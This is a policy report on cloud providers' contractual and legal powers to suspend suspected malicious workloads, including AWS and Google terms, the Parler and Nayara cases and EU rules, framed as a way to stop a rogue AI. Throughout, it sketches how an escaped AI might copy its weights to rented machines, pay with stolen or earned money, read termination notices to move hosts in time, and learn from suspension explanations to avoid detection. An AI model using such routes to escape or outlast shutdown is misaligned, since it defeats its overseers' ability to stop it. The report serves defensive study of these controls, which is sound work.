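# Cloud and compute providers' power to suspend suspected malicious workloads

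## What is a cloud suspension, and why would it matter against a rogue AI?

In a cloud suspension, a provider reversibly cuts off some or all of the computing that a customer rents from it over the internet. The customer's workload is the programs it runs on the provider's machines, along with their data. Providers suspend customers over unpaid bills, suspected fraud, and breaches of the acceptable use policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses such as phishing or attacks on other computers. Termination is harsher because it ends the contract, and the provider may then delete the customer's data.

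A cloud provider can suspend a customer without a court order and without knowing who the customer is. That power could matter against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts on its own, outside the control of its developer or anyone else. Such a system would have to run on somebody's computers. If those computers were rented, the provider could cut it off under its ordinary terms of service, possibly well before any government understood what was happening.

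### How customers rent computing

Renting from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, starts with an account, for which AWS asks for a valid email address and form of payment. Under the customer agreement, the account holder is responsible for everything that happens under the account, including an intruder's actions, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement.

The customer starts virtual machines inside the account. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. Several can share one physical server, and each behaves as if it had the hardware to itself. The customer chooses the operating system and programs, while the provider looks after the hardware, power and network. Customers usually sort their machines and storage into groups with separate permissions, which Google Cloud calls projects and Microsoft Azure calls subscriptions. A billing account holds the payment details and can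 cover several projects.

Credentials are passwords for people and access keys for programs. An access key is a string of characters. Within the key's permissions, software that has a valid one can start machines, copy files or create more keys without a person operating it.

### What a provider can switch off

Providers can suspend service at any of these levels, and the effect on a running program varies a lot between them. The table is based on the published rules of AWS and Google Cloud and on Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*.

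| What the provider cuts off | Running programs | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| A credential (AWS) | Keep running | Stays in place, but the key no longer opens it |
| One machine or other resource (AWS) | The customer loses that resource; the rest carry on | The rest of the account's data stays available |
| A project (Google Cloud) | Google shuts them down | Out of reach; Google marks the project for deletion after nine months |
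| A subscription (Azure) | Machines stop and lose their temporary addresses | Read-only; permanent deletion follows after 1 to 90 days |
| A billing account (Google Cloud) | Everything the account pays for stops | Google may remove some of it for good if the lapse is long |
| A whole account (AWS) | The customer loses control of them | AWS closes the account after 30 days, and the closure becomes permanent 60 days later, when the content goes |

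The narrowest form of suspension has the least effect on a program that is already running. When a customer's key leaks, AWS can attach a ready-made quarantine policy to the user the key belongs to. The policy stops that user from starting machines, creating new users or keys, and calling the AI models on AWS's Bedrock service. AWS says the policy is meant to limit fraudulent charges without affecting existing resources. A rogue AI using a stolen key could no longer expand with it, but a copy already installed on a rented machine would keep running.

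AWS can also disable a single machine or storage area. According to its *Abuse reporting FAQs*, when AWS has to suspend something, its trust and safety team tries to disable only the resources that host the forbidden activity. If a customer misses the deadline in an abuse notice, AWS may act against resources, services or the whole account, according to its *Abuse notice FAQs*. Disabling so little protects honest customers, but if software has spread over forty machines in one account, it could mean removing only one of them.

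Suspending a project at Google Cloud comes closer to a full stop. The workloads shut down, the users lose access, and the owner gets an email explaining how to appeal. Suspending a person has a weaker effect, because their project shuts down only if it has no other active owner. Google advises customers to appoint a second owner for this reason. In some cases Google disables a person's account across all its products, including Drive and Photos, and the same rule applies to their projects.

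It is less clear what happens to running machines when AWS suspends a whole account. A contributor to an older thread on AWS's support forum, *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, said that the customer can no longer reach the machines and that every command to AWS fails, but that AWS does not immediately terminate them. To AWS, terminating a machine means deleting it, so the answer leaves open whether programs keep running in the meantime. That would be the most important question about suspending a rogue AI's account, though it hardly matters when the problem is an unpaid bill. AWS also warns customers who close their own accounts that the change can take several hours to reach every region and service.

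Providers usually keep stored data for weeks or months after a suspension, so a mistaken suspension can be repaired. But this also preserves the weights of a suspended AI model, the numbers it learned in training that make up most of the model. The weights are stored as an ordinary file, which would remain on the provider's disks, unused but available to investigators and in some cases to the customer. Azure's storage becomes read-only, which suggests that someone with a login could still copy the weights out. Microsoft keeps data for 90 days after most subscriptions end so that customers can extract it or renew. Google is stricter. Customers must appeal the suspension before they can get their data back, according to Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ*.

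Even termination applies only to an account, and whoever was behind it can try to open another. In *3.3 Terminate an Account* (2010), a working document from NIST, the US standards institute, the provider sends a notice, optionally freezes the account, disposes of the data, deletes the payment details and revokes the credentials, after which the customer is an unidentified user again. NIST expressly left out the problem of recognising an abusive customer who returns under a new account.

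### Which companies hold the switch

Several companies may stand between a program and the building that houses the machine it runs on. The best known are the large cloud providers. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), so much AI runs on their machines because advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the upfront cost is so high that many developers rent. Smaller companies mainly rent out GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI runs on. Any company that operates the machines itself, large or small, can stop them directly.

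Resellers sell a large cloud's capacity under their own billing, and their powers vary. A Google Cloud reseller can disable billing on a customer's project but cannot access the project. A Microsoft partner company can suspend a subscription it sold. If the suspension lasts until the subscription's term ends, the subscription spends 30 and then 90 days disabled, during which only administrators can reach the data.

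Other companies run platforms on a large provider's cloud, such as a web host with thousands of small sites in its own account. The large providers make these companies responsible for policing their own users. Google Cloud expects them to publish rules, take complaints and remove forbidden content, and AWS's agreement requires customers to suspend any end user they learn has committed a violation. The web host can switch off a single site, but the cloud provider may see only a shared machine, and stopping it would also take down every other site on it.

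Data-centre landlords, at the bottom of the stack, lease space, power, cooling and a network connection to customers who bring their own computers. A landlord can cut the electricity or the network connection to a rack of machines but cannot single out one program running on them.

A hosted model is run by its owner or a cloud, and customers use it over the internet. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer hosted models from their definition of a compute provider, because the customer pays for a model's answers and never gets the hardware. This difference could determine who is able to stop a rogue AI. If an AI agent consists of a small control program on one machine that sends its difficult reasoning to a hosted model elsewhere, the company serving the model can disable the agent by rejecting its access key, wherever the control program runs. An AI that runs on its own copy of its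 weights doesn't depend on such a company, so only someone who controls its hardware can stop it.

### Why a rogue AI would need somebody's machines

In this report, a *rogue* AI is one that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses the term this way, following the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A criminal's AI tool is not rogue in this sense, however much damage it does, because a person still directs it.

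An AI system acts only while chips are executing it, so stopping the machine stops the system unless another copy is running elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes persistence against shutdown largely as copying code and weights onto new hardware, and it lists passing a cloud company's identity checks as one of the key steps of self-replication. Another step is paying for computing, and some tests check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet because money of any kind can easily be used to buy computing.

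How much hardware a rogue AI would need is less settled. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may require specialised infrastructure and far more machines than smaller ones, which would push a rogue frontier system towards data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) instead treats frontier models as small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster.

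An AI could end up running on rented machines in several ways. It might stay in the cloud account where its developer was running it. It might open an account with money it had earned or stolen, take over an honest customer's account, or find a person willing to rent on its behalf. In each case, it would be using an account with a provider.

### The case for acting on suspicion

Most ways of stopping a dangerous actor start with identifying it. Police look for a suspect, and a government considering retaliation has to know its target. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and debate courses of action before recommending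 anything. Even if the attacker is identified, threats might not help much. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence depends on an adversary that weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that sanctions and legal liability may lose their effect on an AI that does neither.

A cloud provider can suspend a workload without knowing who or what is behind it. AWS's agreement lets the company suspend service if it reasonably determines that someone's use poses a security risk to AWS or anybody else. If a rented machine is trying stolen passwords on hospital networks, AWS may stop it whether the customer is a student, a criminal gang, a business with a hijacked account, or an AI. AWS doesn't have to discover the attack itself, because anyone can send it an abuse report. It then traces the activity to a customer, partly through the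 IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) in use at the time.

The low bar of proof is easier to defend because suspension is reversible. A provider that cuts off the wrong customer causes an outage that may be expensive, but it can restore the service. Waiting could do far more harm than a mistaken suspension. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that shutting down an AI confined to data centres is relatively straightforward technically, but may not be feasible once the system has spread widely across personal computers. The remedies that researchers discuss for that later stage include using electromagnetic pulses to knock out electronics over a wide area and trying to shut down the global internet.

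Heim and colleagues list disabling an uncontrollable, worm-like AI system among the things a compute provider could do as an enforcer. They proposed a scheme in which regulators write rules for AI companies and providers help enforce them. This report tests the bolder argument that private firms could be the first to stop a rogue AI without any new scheme, using the contracts they already have.

Suspension can stop a rogue AI only if four conditions hold. First, the provider's contract and the law must allow it to suspend the AI for what it is doing. This condition would be hardest to meet if the AI paid its bills and attacked nobody. Second, the provider must have enough evidence for a reasonable suspicion, even though it normally does not look inside its customers' machines. Third, it must be willing to risk cutting off an innocent, paying customer, and it must act before the AI copies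 itself elsewhere. Fourth, every copy that matters must be running on machines controlled by a provider that is willing to act.

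## What do providers' contracts let them do, and on how much suspicion?

AWS and Google publish the standard contracts that customers accept with a click, and these contracts give both companies wide powers to suspend a rogue AI. Either company can cut off a workload that breaks into other computers or is paid for with stolen money, usually immediately and at most after a day's warning. A workload that harms nobody and whose bills are paid is much safer from removal, because the surest way for either company to remove it takes 30 days.

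### AWS needs only a reasonable determination

Section 4.1 of AWS's customer agreement lets it suspend some or all of a customer's services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that one of the listed grounds applies. Several grounds are financial, such as unpaid bills or bankruptcy, and another is a material (serious) breach of the contract. The grounds most useful against a rogue AI concern how the customer uses the services. AWS can suspend them if the use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, could harm AWS's systems or another customer's, could expose AWS or anyone else to legal liability, or could be fraudulent.

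The word "could" sets a low bar. AWS only has to find that fraud is a reasonable possibility, not that the customer has committed it. The security ground is similar, since a risk may never materialize. Section 4.1 sets no probability threshold and doesn't explain what makes a determination reasonable. Presumably AWS would need grounds that a sensible outsider could accept. Logs of a machine trying ten thousand passwords on a hospital's login page would surely be enough. An anonymous tip that a rogue AI is somewhere on AWS probably would not be, because it doesn't point to any particular customer.

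AWS must notify the customer, but it can do so at the moment it cuts the service. The suspension clause gives the customer no time to fix the problem, no appeal, and no promise that AWS will restore service afterwards. AWS can keep charging fees during the suspension.

Termination is usually slower. Either side can end the contract if the other commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of being told. AWS can also terminate a customer it has suspended, either after 30 days if the problem remains unfixed or immediately if it can't be fixed. It can also end any customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

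AWS may also terminate a contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which matters in emergencies because a request can fall well short of a court order. AWS promises to disclose a customer's files only where the law or a binding government order makes that necessary. So under its contract, AWS could shut down a workload at an official's request but refuse to show that official what had been running.

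These powers are not a recent response to AI. AWS's *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026), the company's log of revisions to the agreement, lists no change to the suspension or termination clauses in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Most of the entries concern postal addresses and which Amazon subsidiary contracts with customers in each country.

### Google's 24 hours, and the ways around them

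Google starts with a gentler notice-and-cure procedure. Under its terms of service of 1 June 2026, Google will notify a customer when it becomes aware of a breach of the acceptable use policy and ask for a correction (Google, 2026). If the customer has not corrected the violation within 24 hours, Google may suspend all or part of the service until the customer does.

The next clause, section 4.2, lets Google skip the 24 hours in four situations, and each has its own standard of belief:

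- Google reasonably believes that it needs to suspend the customer to protect its services, the infrastructure behind them, or other customers and their users.
- Google suspects that an outsider has got into the account.
- Google reasonably believes that the law requires an immediate suspension.
- The customer is in breach of the contract's list of restrictions, or of the extra terms for a particular service.

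Google can suspend on suspicion alone only when it suspects that an intruder is using a customer's account. This makes sense because the customer is the likely victim and would usually want the intruder stopped. It also means that Google could more easily suspend an AI that hijacked an honest customer's account than one that opened its own. *Respond to abuse notifications and warnings in Google Cloud*, a Google Cloud help page, lists "potentially compromised" credentials as an example of abuse, along with malware and phishing.

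The fourth situation has the strictest wording, because it requires an actual breach, not just a reasonable belief that one occurred. But it may leave the 24-hour rule with no effect, because one of the listed restrictions forbids using the services in violation of the acceptable use policy. Section 4.2 applies "notwithstanding" section 4.1, so it seems to permit immediate suspension for a violation that would otherwise get 24 hours under section 4.1.

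A customer's lawyer would object that this reading makes the 24-hour period meaningless. The two clauses can be reconciled. Section 4.1 covers violations by the customer or any of its end users, while the fourth situation requires a breach by the customer, who must not commit a violation or allow one. If the clauses are read this way, a web host would get a day to remove a phishing page put up by one of its users, while a customer who built the page could lose service at once. The contract doesn't settle the matter, so a cautious customer should assume that it has 24 hours only if Google chooses to allow them.

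Google has revised these terms twice since June, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' contracts. Its before-and-after comparison of the 2 September version shows no change to the suspension section, but Google added a power to suspend customers who use slow payment methods, such as bank transfers, if it reasonably determines that they may not pay. Google also added a right to terminate immediately for a material breach that it reasonably considers incurable, which brings its termination terms close to AWS's.

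According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the version dated 12 October extends the list of restrictions to AI agents and keeps the 24-hour rule. Google's own acceptable use policy now also covers customers' use of AI agents, so a customer can't excuse a phishing campaign by saying an agent ran it. The change probably makes little difference for a rogue AI, because Google already held customers responsible for any use of their accounts.

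| | AWS suspension | Google, after a warning | Google, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Security risk, possible harm to AWS or its customers, possible liability or fraud, material breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | Breach of the acceptable use policy | Threat to Google's services or customers, suspected intruder, legal duty, breach of the restrictions |
| Standard of belief | AWS reasonably determines that a ground applies | Google becomes aware of a violation | Reasonable belief for threats and legal duties, suspicion for intruders, an actual breach for the restrictions |
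| Notice | At the moment of suspension | 24 hours before | None in advance; reasons on request |
| Time to fix the problem | None | 24 hours | None |
| Return of service | No promise in the suspension clause | When the customer corrects the violation | When the cause is resolved |
| Appeal | None in the suspension clause | Google usually answers within two business days | The same |
| Most the provider would owe | 12 months of fees for the service involved | 12 months of fees for the service involved | The same |

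Google lists the appeal times on a help page, where it also warns that it may suspend a project without notice if a violation creates an emergency security issue. Every provider writes its own contract, so neither of these determines what Microsoft or a small GPU rental company may do.

### Permission to look inside

The two companies have given themselves different rights to look for evidence that would support a reasonable belief. Google's threshold for investigating is low. It reserves the right to investigate any potential violation of its acceptable use policy, which may include reviewing the customer's applications, data and projects.

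AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to provide and maintain its services or to obey the law. It makes no separate exception for investigating abuse. AWS could argue that keeping attackers off its machines is part of maintaining the service, but a customer could answer that the exception was meant for repairs. Under the published wording, Google has a clearer right than AWS to open a suspected AI's files, though AWS's right to suspend the AI without opening them is clearer than Google's.

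If its automated tools detect possible abuse of its hosted generative AI services, Google may also log the customer's prompts to decide whether a violation has occurred. A change log from Google (2026) dates this clause to October 2024. The clause wouldn't help against an AI running from its own weights on a plain virtual machine.

### What a wrongful suspension would cost

Both contracts keep the provider's financial liability for mistakes low. AWS limits its total liability to what the customer paid, in the 12 months before the liability arose, for the services that gave rise to it. It also excludes liability entirely for some losses, including lost profits, lost customers and the unavailability of the service itself.

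If AWS mistakenly suspended an online shop that pays it $2,000 a month, and the shop lost $300,000 in sales over three days, AWS's liability would be capped at $24,000. The shop would struggle to recover even that much, because the agreement excludes liability for both lost sales and outages. AWS also doesn't owe service credits, the small refunds it gives for ordinary downtime, for any period of suspension.

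Google uses the same 12-month formula and also excludes lost revenue and profits. Its liability limit for free services is $5,000. Google's limits don't apply to fraud, and both companies accept that they can't exclude liability where the law forbids it. AWS added references to these legal restrictions in September 2025, along with separate wording for customers in the European Union.

A liability cap based on past fees protects the provider best against its newest customers. If an AI opened an account last week and has paid $400, its maximum claim would be $400, assuming anyone could bring the claim on its behalf. An established company with an intruder in its account could have a cap in the millions. Under these contracts, a provider therefore has the least reason to hesitate before suspending a new, unknown account, which is the kind a newly escaped AI might open.

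The provider faces more legal risk if it leaves a dangerous workload running and the victims sue. Both contracts require the customer to indemnify the provider, which means paying for claims that outsiders bring over the customer's conduct. That promise is worth something from a bank or a retailer, but it would be worth almost nothing from a rogue AI with a wallet of stolen cryptocurrency, and the provider would have to carry any liability itself. AWS's power to suspend when a use could expose it to liability looks well suited to that situation.

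### Customers with a contract of their own

Large customers don't always accept the published terms. Google states at the top of its agreement that the online version doesn't apply to a customer who has signed an offline one. Google also has separate wording for public bodies. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to US government bodies, hosts Google terms which acknowledge that the customer may be subject to freedom-of-information laws, a clause that a contract for private firms wouldn't need.

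A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for more than that, such as three days to fix a violation instead of one, a phone call to a named contact before the provider suspends anything, or a higher limit on damages. The customer could not secure these promises from AWS just by adding them to a purchase order, because under its standard agreement AWS is not bound by different or additional terms in that document.

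A frontier AI developer that rents tens of thousands of chips is much more likely to have negotiated its own contract than a student renting one machine. If the developer lost control of a model running in its cloud account, the clause governing how fast the provider could act might therefore be one the public has never seen. The developer would presumably want the model stopped and could ask the provider to do it. Any limits in that clause would become a problem if the developer disagreed that anything was wrong.

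Google's published terms still apply to customers who buy through a reseller. According to Google's overview of suspensions for resellers, the reseller also sets terms of use for these customers, can suspend them itself, and must give them an acceptable explanation. Customers must then work with the reseller to get the suspension lifted. Google describes its own suspensions of these customers as rare. An outsider who wanted a resold workload stopped might therefore have to convince the reseller first, although Google can still act without the reseller.

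### Platforms must police their own users

A rogue workload could also sit one level further down, among the end users of a platform that itself rents from a large cloud.

AWS requires platforms to suspend an offending end user immediately once they become aware of the violation. This clause doesn't require a platform to search for violations, so one that never checks its complaints inbox might not learn of a violation for weeks. AWS covers that gap by holding the platform responsible for everything its users do. If the platform won't act, AWS can suspend the end user's access or the platform's.

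Since February 2023, Google has required platforms to publish rules, handle complaints and monitor a channel that Google can use to contact them. These duties apply only to customers whose primary use of the cloud is to host other people's content or to help third parties trade with each other, such as video sites and marketplaces. It is less clear whether they apply to a platform that lets strangers run their own programs, since an AI agent is not obviously "content".

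A platform outside that group must still ensure that its end users comply with the contract, and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent and stop unauthorised use. It also has a financial reason to do so, because it must indemnify Google if a user's breach leads to a lawsuit.

Each extra company between a rogue AI and the cloud provider could delay a suspension. Google might notify the platform and give it a day to correct the problem. The platform might spend part of that day working out which of its users the complaint was about. Google could act without waiting if it judged that its other customers were in danger, but this might hurt the platform's honest users.

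### Three versions of the same workload

Suppose an AI agent is running on one rented virtual machine, in an account with a working email address and a payment card, and neither company knows the customer is an AI. The time the contracts allow depends on what the agent does.

In the first version, the agent scans thousands of strangers' computers, sending connection requests to find ones it could break into. AWS's security ground for suspension covers this because it includes risks to any third party. Once AWS sends notice, it can suspend the agent immediately, without having to show that the scan broke any law or led to a break-in.

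Google's acceptable use policy is less explicit. It forbids unauthorised access to Google's own services and equipment, but has no equivalent ban covering other people's computers. Google would have to rely on its broader bans on illegal activity, on unlawful or invasive purposes, and on violating the legal rights of others. It is unclear whether scanning alone would violate these bans, because security researchers do a lot of it. If the agent broke into a machine or spread a worm, the violation would be hard to dispute.

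Google could then give 24 hours' warning, or treat the violation as a breach of the restrictions and suspend the agent immediately. It could suspend the agent to protect its own services and customers only if the scan threatened them too, for instance because other networks started to block Google's addresses. So the agent has no guaranteed time before suspension at AWS, and between zero and 24 hours at Google.

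In the second version, the agent attacks nobody but pays with stolen cards. This is the simplest case for AWS, because its agreement allows suspension for use that could be fraudulent. AWS can act on a suspicious pattern, such as six cards with six different names in two days, before any cardholder complains. The agent also breaches the agreement if it opens several accounts to get around the limits on how much one customer may rent.

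Google's contract has no general ground for suspending a customer over possible fraud. Its acceptable use policy forbids fraudulent purposes, so the same choice between 24 hours and immediate suspension applies. Once a card fails, Google can also suspend for any late payment without allowing time to fix it. If it reasonably determines from objective criteria that a customer may be dishonest or unable to pay, it can charge more often or demand payment in advance. Demanding advance payment might stop an agent that has run out of cards nearly as well as suspension would. The new power over slow payment methods wouldn't help against that agent, but it would if the agent had promised a bank transfer.

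In the third version, the agent pays with money it has earned by translating documents, attacks nobody, and has happy customers. This is the hard case because, without a violation, AWS and Google are left mainly with the right to end the contract for any reason, and both must give 30 days' notice to do so. The notice goes to the account's email address, so the agent would read it and could spend the month looking for another host.

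After terminating a customer without cause, AWS leaves the customer's content in place for another 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it if all its bills are paid. A rogue AI that had paid its bills and was terminated this way would have 60 days in total to retrieve its own weights. AWS makes no such promise to customers it terminates for cause.

There may be quicker ways. AWS could argue that an AI under nobody's control poses a security risk to third parties whatever it has done so far, since the clause requires only a risk, not a violation. But the risk has to come from the customer's use of the services, and months of honest translation are poor evidence of danger. AWS would have a much better case if the developer had warned it that the same model had tried to break into computers during testing. Google would find the argument harder to make because its ground for protective suspension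 covers only its own services and customers.

AWS can terminate service immediately at a government official's request, whereas Google must reasonably believe that the law requires it to stop providing service. In a country with no law against autonomous AI systems, this difference could determine whether the agent is shut down the same day or the next month.

AWS can also change its agreement and policies at any time, and the new terms normally take effect when it posts them. In principle, it could post a rule that every AI agent must have a responsible human operator and suspend the translator for a material breach the same day, though a court might disapprove. Most material changes to Google's terms take effect 30 days after posting, so adding a rule would be no faster than ending the contract.

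### Would AWS have the right to shut down an escaped model?

The provider would almost certainly have the right to suspend the workload, and in most realistic cases it could do so the same day. The translating agent is a useful test of the contracts, but a model that had really escaped would have difficulty operating without breaking any rules.

If a model copied itself out of its developer's systems and into a new cloud account, its weights would usually be the first problem. Every customer assures AWS that it or its licensors own all the rights in the content it uploads. The weights would still belong to the developer, so this assurance would be false from the first upload. A single email from the developer, identifying the account and the file, could give AWS a reasonable basis for finding a material breach. A possible lawsuit by the developer would also make the liability ground relevant.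 Google's ban on violating other people's intellectual property would cover the same facts.

Anyone who accepts the AWS agreement states that they are legally able to enter into contracts. No AI system has that capacity today, so an account that an AI opened for itself would rest on a false statement. There might not even be a valid contract, and then probably no one could claim that AWS had broken it. Before AWS could act on this, it would have to find out that its customer was an AI, which it couldn't tell from an email address and a working card.

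A person who rents the machine under their own name and runs a model whose weights anyone can download avoids both problems, because they can sign a contract and have permission to use the weights. If the AI then escaped their control but kept paying and followed the rules, AWS would have to give 30 days' notice or rely on a contestable claim of security risk. The contracts therefore give providers the least power over a rule-abiding AI that escaped from an ordinary user, and the most over one that escaped from a leading laboratory.

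Every version allows the provider to suspend workloads but doesn't oblige it to. Google's agreement expressly rules out any benefit to third parties, so a hospital under attack from a machine on Google Cloud couldn't use Google's contract with the attacker to make Google switch the machine off.

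## What does the law require of a provider that suspends a customer?

In the United States, a cloud provider generally doesn't need a court's permission to suspend a customer. The contract gives it the right, so a customer who objects has to sue. EU law adds duties, but most apply when the suspension begins or later. The law restricts what providers may tell others about a customer more tightly than it restricts suspension. The United States does not yet require providers to identify their customers.

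### Why the customer has to go to court

Constitutional rights limit what a government may do to people, which is why police usually need a warrant to seize a suspect's computer. Those rights mostly don't bind private companies. A provider can also suspend an account without anyone's help, because the account runs on the provider's own machines.

A customer who wants the service back quickly must ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts until the trial. In a US federal court, the customer must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an order would serve the public interest. The federal appeals court for the western states also accepts a customer who raises serious questions about the merits but can't show that it will probably win, but only if the hardships tip sharply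 towards the customer and it meets the requirements on irreparable harm and the public interest.

The customer normally stays offline while the judge decides. A rogue AI would be in a weaker position than any company because it can't sue in its own name. A person or company would have to sue for it, and the provider's lawyers would surely ask what the workload was.

### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

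The best-known test of a provider's power to suspend a customer came in January 2021. Parler, a social network that called itself a conservative alternative to Twitter, had rented computing from AWS since June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. It preferred to remove as few posts as possible. According to the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, AWS said it had received reports of posts inciting violence and had repeatedly raised them with Parler. Parler replied that AWS knew Parler was working on the problem and had seemed keen to expand their business together.

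On 6 January, supporters of President Trump marched on Congress, and a deadly riot followed at the Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later. Many users then moved to Parler, which developed a backlog of about 26,000 posts that it admitted might encourage violence. On 9 January, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the whole account at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January, and Parler went offline that night.

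Parler sued AWS on the morning of 11 January and asked the court to order service restored immediately, without first hearing from AWS. Judge Barbara Rothstein told Parler to notify AWS first. AWS replied the next day, the judge held a video hearing on 14 January, and she refused the injunction on 21 January. This was quick for a court, but Parler had been offline for ten days by then.

Parler made three claims, and Rothstein thought all of them would probably fail:

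- **Antitrust.** Parler alleged that AWS had suspended it to help Twitter, in breach of the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rothstein called the evidence "dwindlingly slight". An AWS executive swore that the two companies had never discussed Parler, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service, so it could not have suspended Twitter for similar posts.
- **Breach of contract.** Parler relied on a clause giving it 30 days to fix a material breach. The next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and a breach by Parler gave it that right. Parler did not deny that its users' posts broke AWS's rules.
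- **Interference with Parler's business.** This claim required an improper purpose or improper means, and a company that uses its legal rights in good faith has neither.

Parler also told the court that it faced extinction. Rothstein accepted that the loss of a whole business can be irreparable harm but made no finding on whether Parler would go out of business. She noted that Parler had admitted damages could compensate for much of the harm. She found that an injunction would hamper AWS's efforts to stop people using its services to promote violence, and rejected the idea that the public interest required AWS to host such posts.

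AWS insisted that it had suspended Parler, not terminated it. Rothstein thought the difference didn't matter at that stage, because the contract allowed both in the same circumstances. It could matter more today, because AWS must now usually wait 30 days before terminating a customer it has suspended. A customer in Parler's position would now have a better argument against losing its data, though not against being taken offline.

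*Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that contract claims against web hosts almost never succeed, because every hosting agreement lets the host suspend customers and the host usually decides whether a customer has broken the rules. It still considers it unfair that a 30-day clause could have so little effect. Goldman, one of the two lawyers who contributed to the post, has less sympathy for Parler and thinks AWS's request that it clean up its site was reasonable. The post also notes that AWS had invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from many lawsuits over their users' content and over decisions to remove it. The court ruled for AWS without mentioning that defence.

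Parler found another host and was back online in about five weeks. On 2 March it dropped the federal case and, within hours, filed a new one in a Washington state court (MyNorthwest, *Parler drops Amazon lawsuit, then files new one in King County court*, 2021). Amazon moved the new case to federal court (Government Technology, *Conservative Social Media Platform Moves to Sue Amazon*), but Rothstein sent it back (The Chronicle, *Parler's Dispute With Amazon Headed Back to King County Superior Court*). The outcome in state court is unclear, but neither federal case produced a final ruling on whether AWS had broken its contract.

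The Parler ruling is therefore good evidence that a provider can suspend a customer first and defend the decision later, but weaker evidence about a provider that acts on a mistaken suspicion. Parler admitted the facts that mattered most, so Judge Rothstein did not have to decide how much evidence AWS needed. If AWS suspended a hospital's account because the hospital's software resembled an escaped AI, the hospital would deny any breach and would have a much stronger claim that the public interest favoured restoring service.

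### Later disputes

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and cloud services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions affecting the company. Nayara sued, asking the Delhi High Court for urgent relief. It said it had paid for its licences in full and had lost access to its own data, and it argued that neither Indian law nor its contract allowed the suspension. Nayara withdrew its plea after the services were restored (Thyagarajan, 2025, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*).

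The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. By the next hearing, two days later, Microsoft had restored the services, and Nayara withdrew its request. The judge allowed Nayara to return to court if the trouble recurred. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025), the sanctions had already forced Nayara to cut output at a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels a day.

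The court never decided whether Microsoft had the right to suspend Nayara, and the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit changed Microsoft's mind. But the case suggests that a large customer with good lawyers can pressure a provider within days, even without a ruling. A company whose account had been taken over by an AI could apply the same pressure if it didn't believe the provider's explanation.

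American courts have continued to take broad termination clauses at face value. Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026) describes a nationwide class action over Google's decision to end a free version of its office software. The contract let Google stop providing the software "at any time and for any reason". The judge held that this defeated the contract claim, and a claim under California's unfair competition law also failed. The ruling supports a provider's right to withdraw a service, but the court did not assess a provider's judgement about a security threat, because Google was ending a product rather than reacting to an attack.

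### European duties that start with the suspension

The EU's Digital Services Act puts more duties on a provider than US law does. It covers hosting services, which store information for their customers, and places extra duties on online platforms, which also spread that information to the public. According to the text of the act published by the Council of the European Union (2022), a social network is an online platform, but a cloud company that only supplies the computers that the network runs on is not. The table shows the duties most relevant to suspension.

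| Duty | Does it apply to a cloud host? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Accept electronic notices about illegal content from anyone | Yes | At all times; the host must decide in a timely way |
| Give the customer reasons for a restriction | Yes, if the host has an electronic address for the customer | No later than the day the restriction starts |
| Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Yes | Promptly |
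| Publish a report on content moderation | Yes, except for small companies | At least once a year |
| Run a free complaints system with human oversight | Only if it is also an online platform, and not a small one | For at least six months after the decision |
| Take part in disputes before an independent body | Only if it is also an online platform, and not a small one | After the decision |

None of these duties requires a host to wait before suspending a customer. Under the act, a host is exempt from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly to keep the exemption. A complaint counts as knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that something was illegal. General awareness that some customers misbehave isn't enough. A European host would find it hard to safely ignore an abuse report that gave a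 machine's address, the time of an attack, and the malware stored on the machine.

When giving reasons, the host must describe the facts it relied on, the law or contract term it applied, whether software took part in the decision, and how the customer can challenge it. If a rogue AI were reading the account's email from somewhere else, that explanation could help it avoid detection next time. The act requires the host to be only as specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, which might justify leaving out details of a detection method, but it has no general exception for security investigations.

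The duty covers restrictions that a host imposes because information supplied by the customer is illegal or breaks the host's terms. It does not cover a suspension over an unpaid bill. A program stored on a rented machine is information, so the duty probably covers a suspension for malware. The act's requirements are less clear when the only evidence is suspicious network traffic.

Hosts must also enforce their terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, with regard for the rights of everyone involved. A provider might struggle to justify cutting off an entire university because of one hacked laboratory machine. It could still stop that machine at once, so the rule limits the scope of a suspension more than its speed. If an AI had already spread through most of the university's machines, suspending the whole account would be easier to justify.

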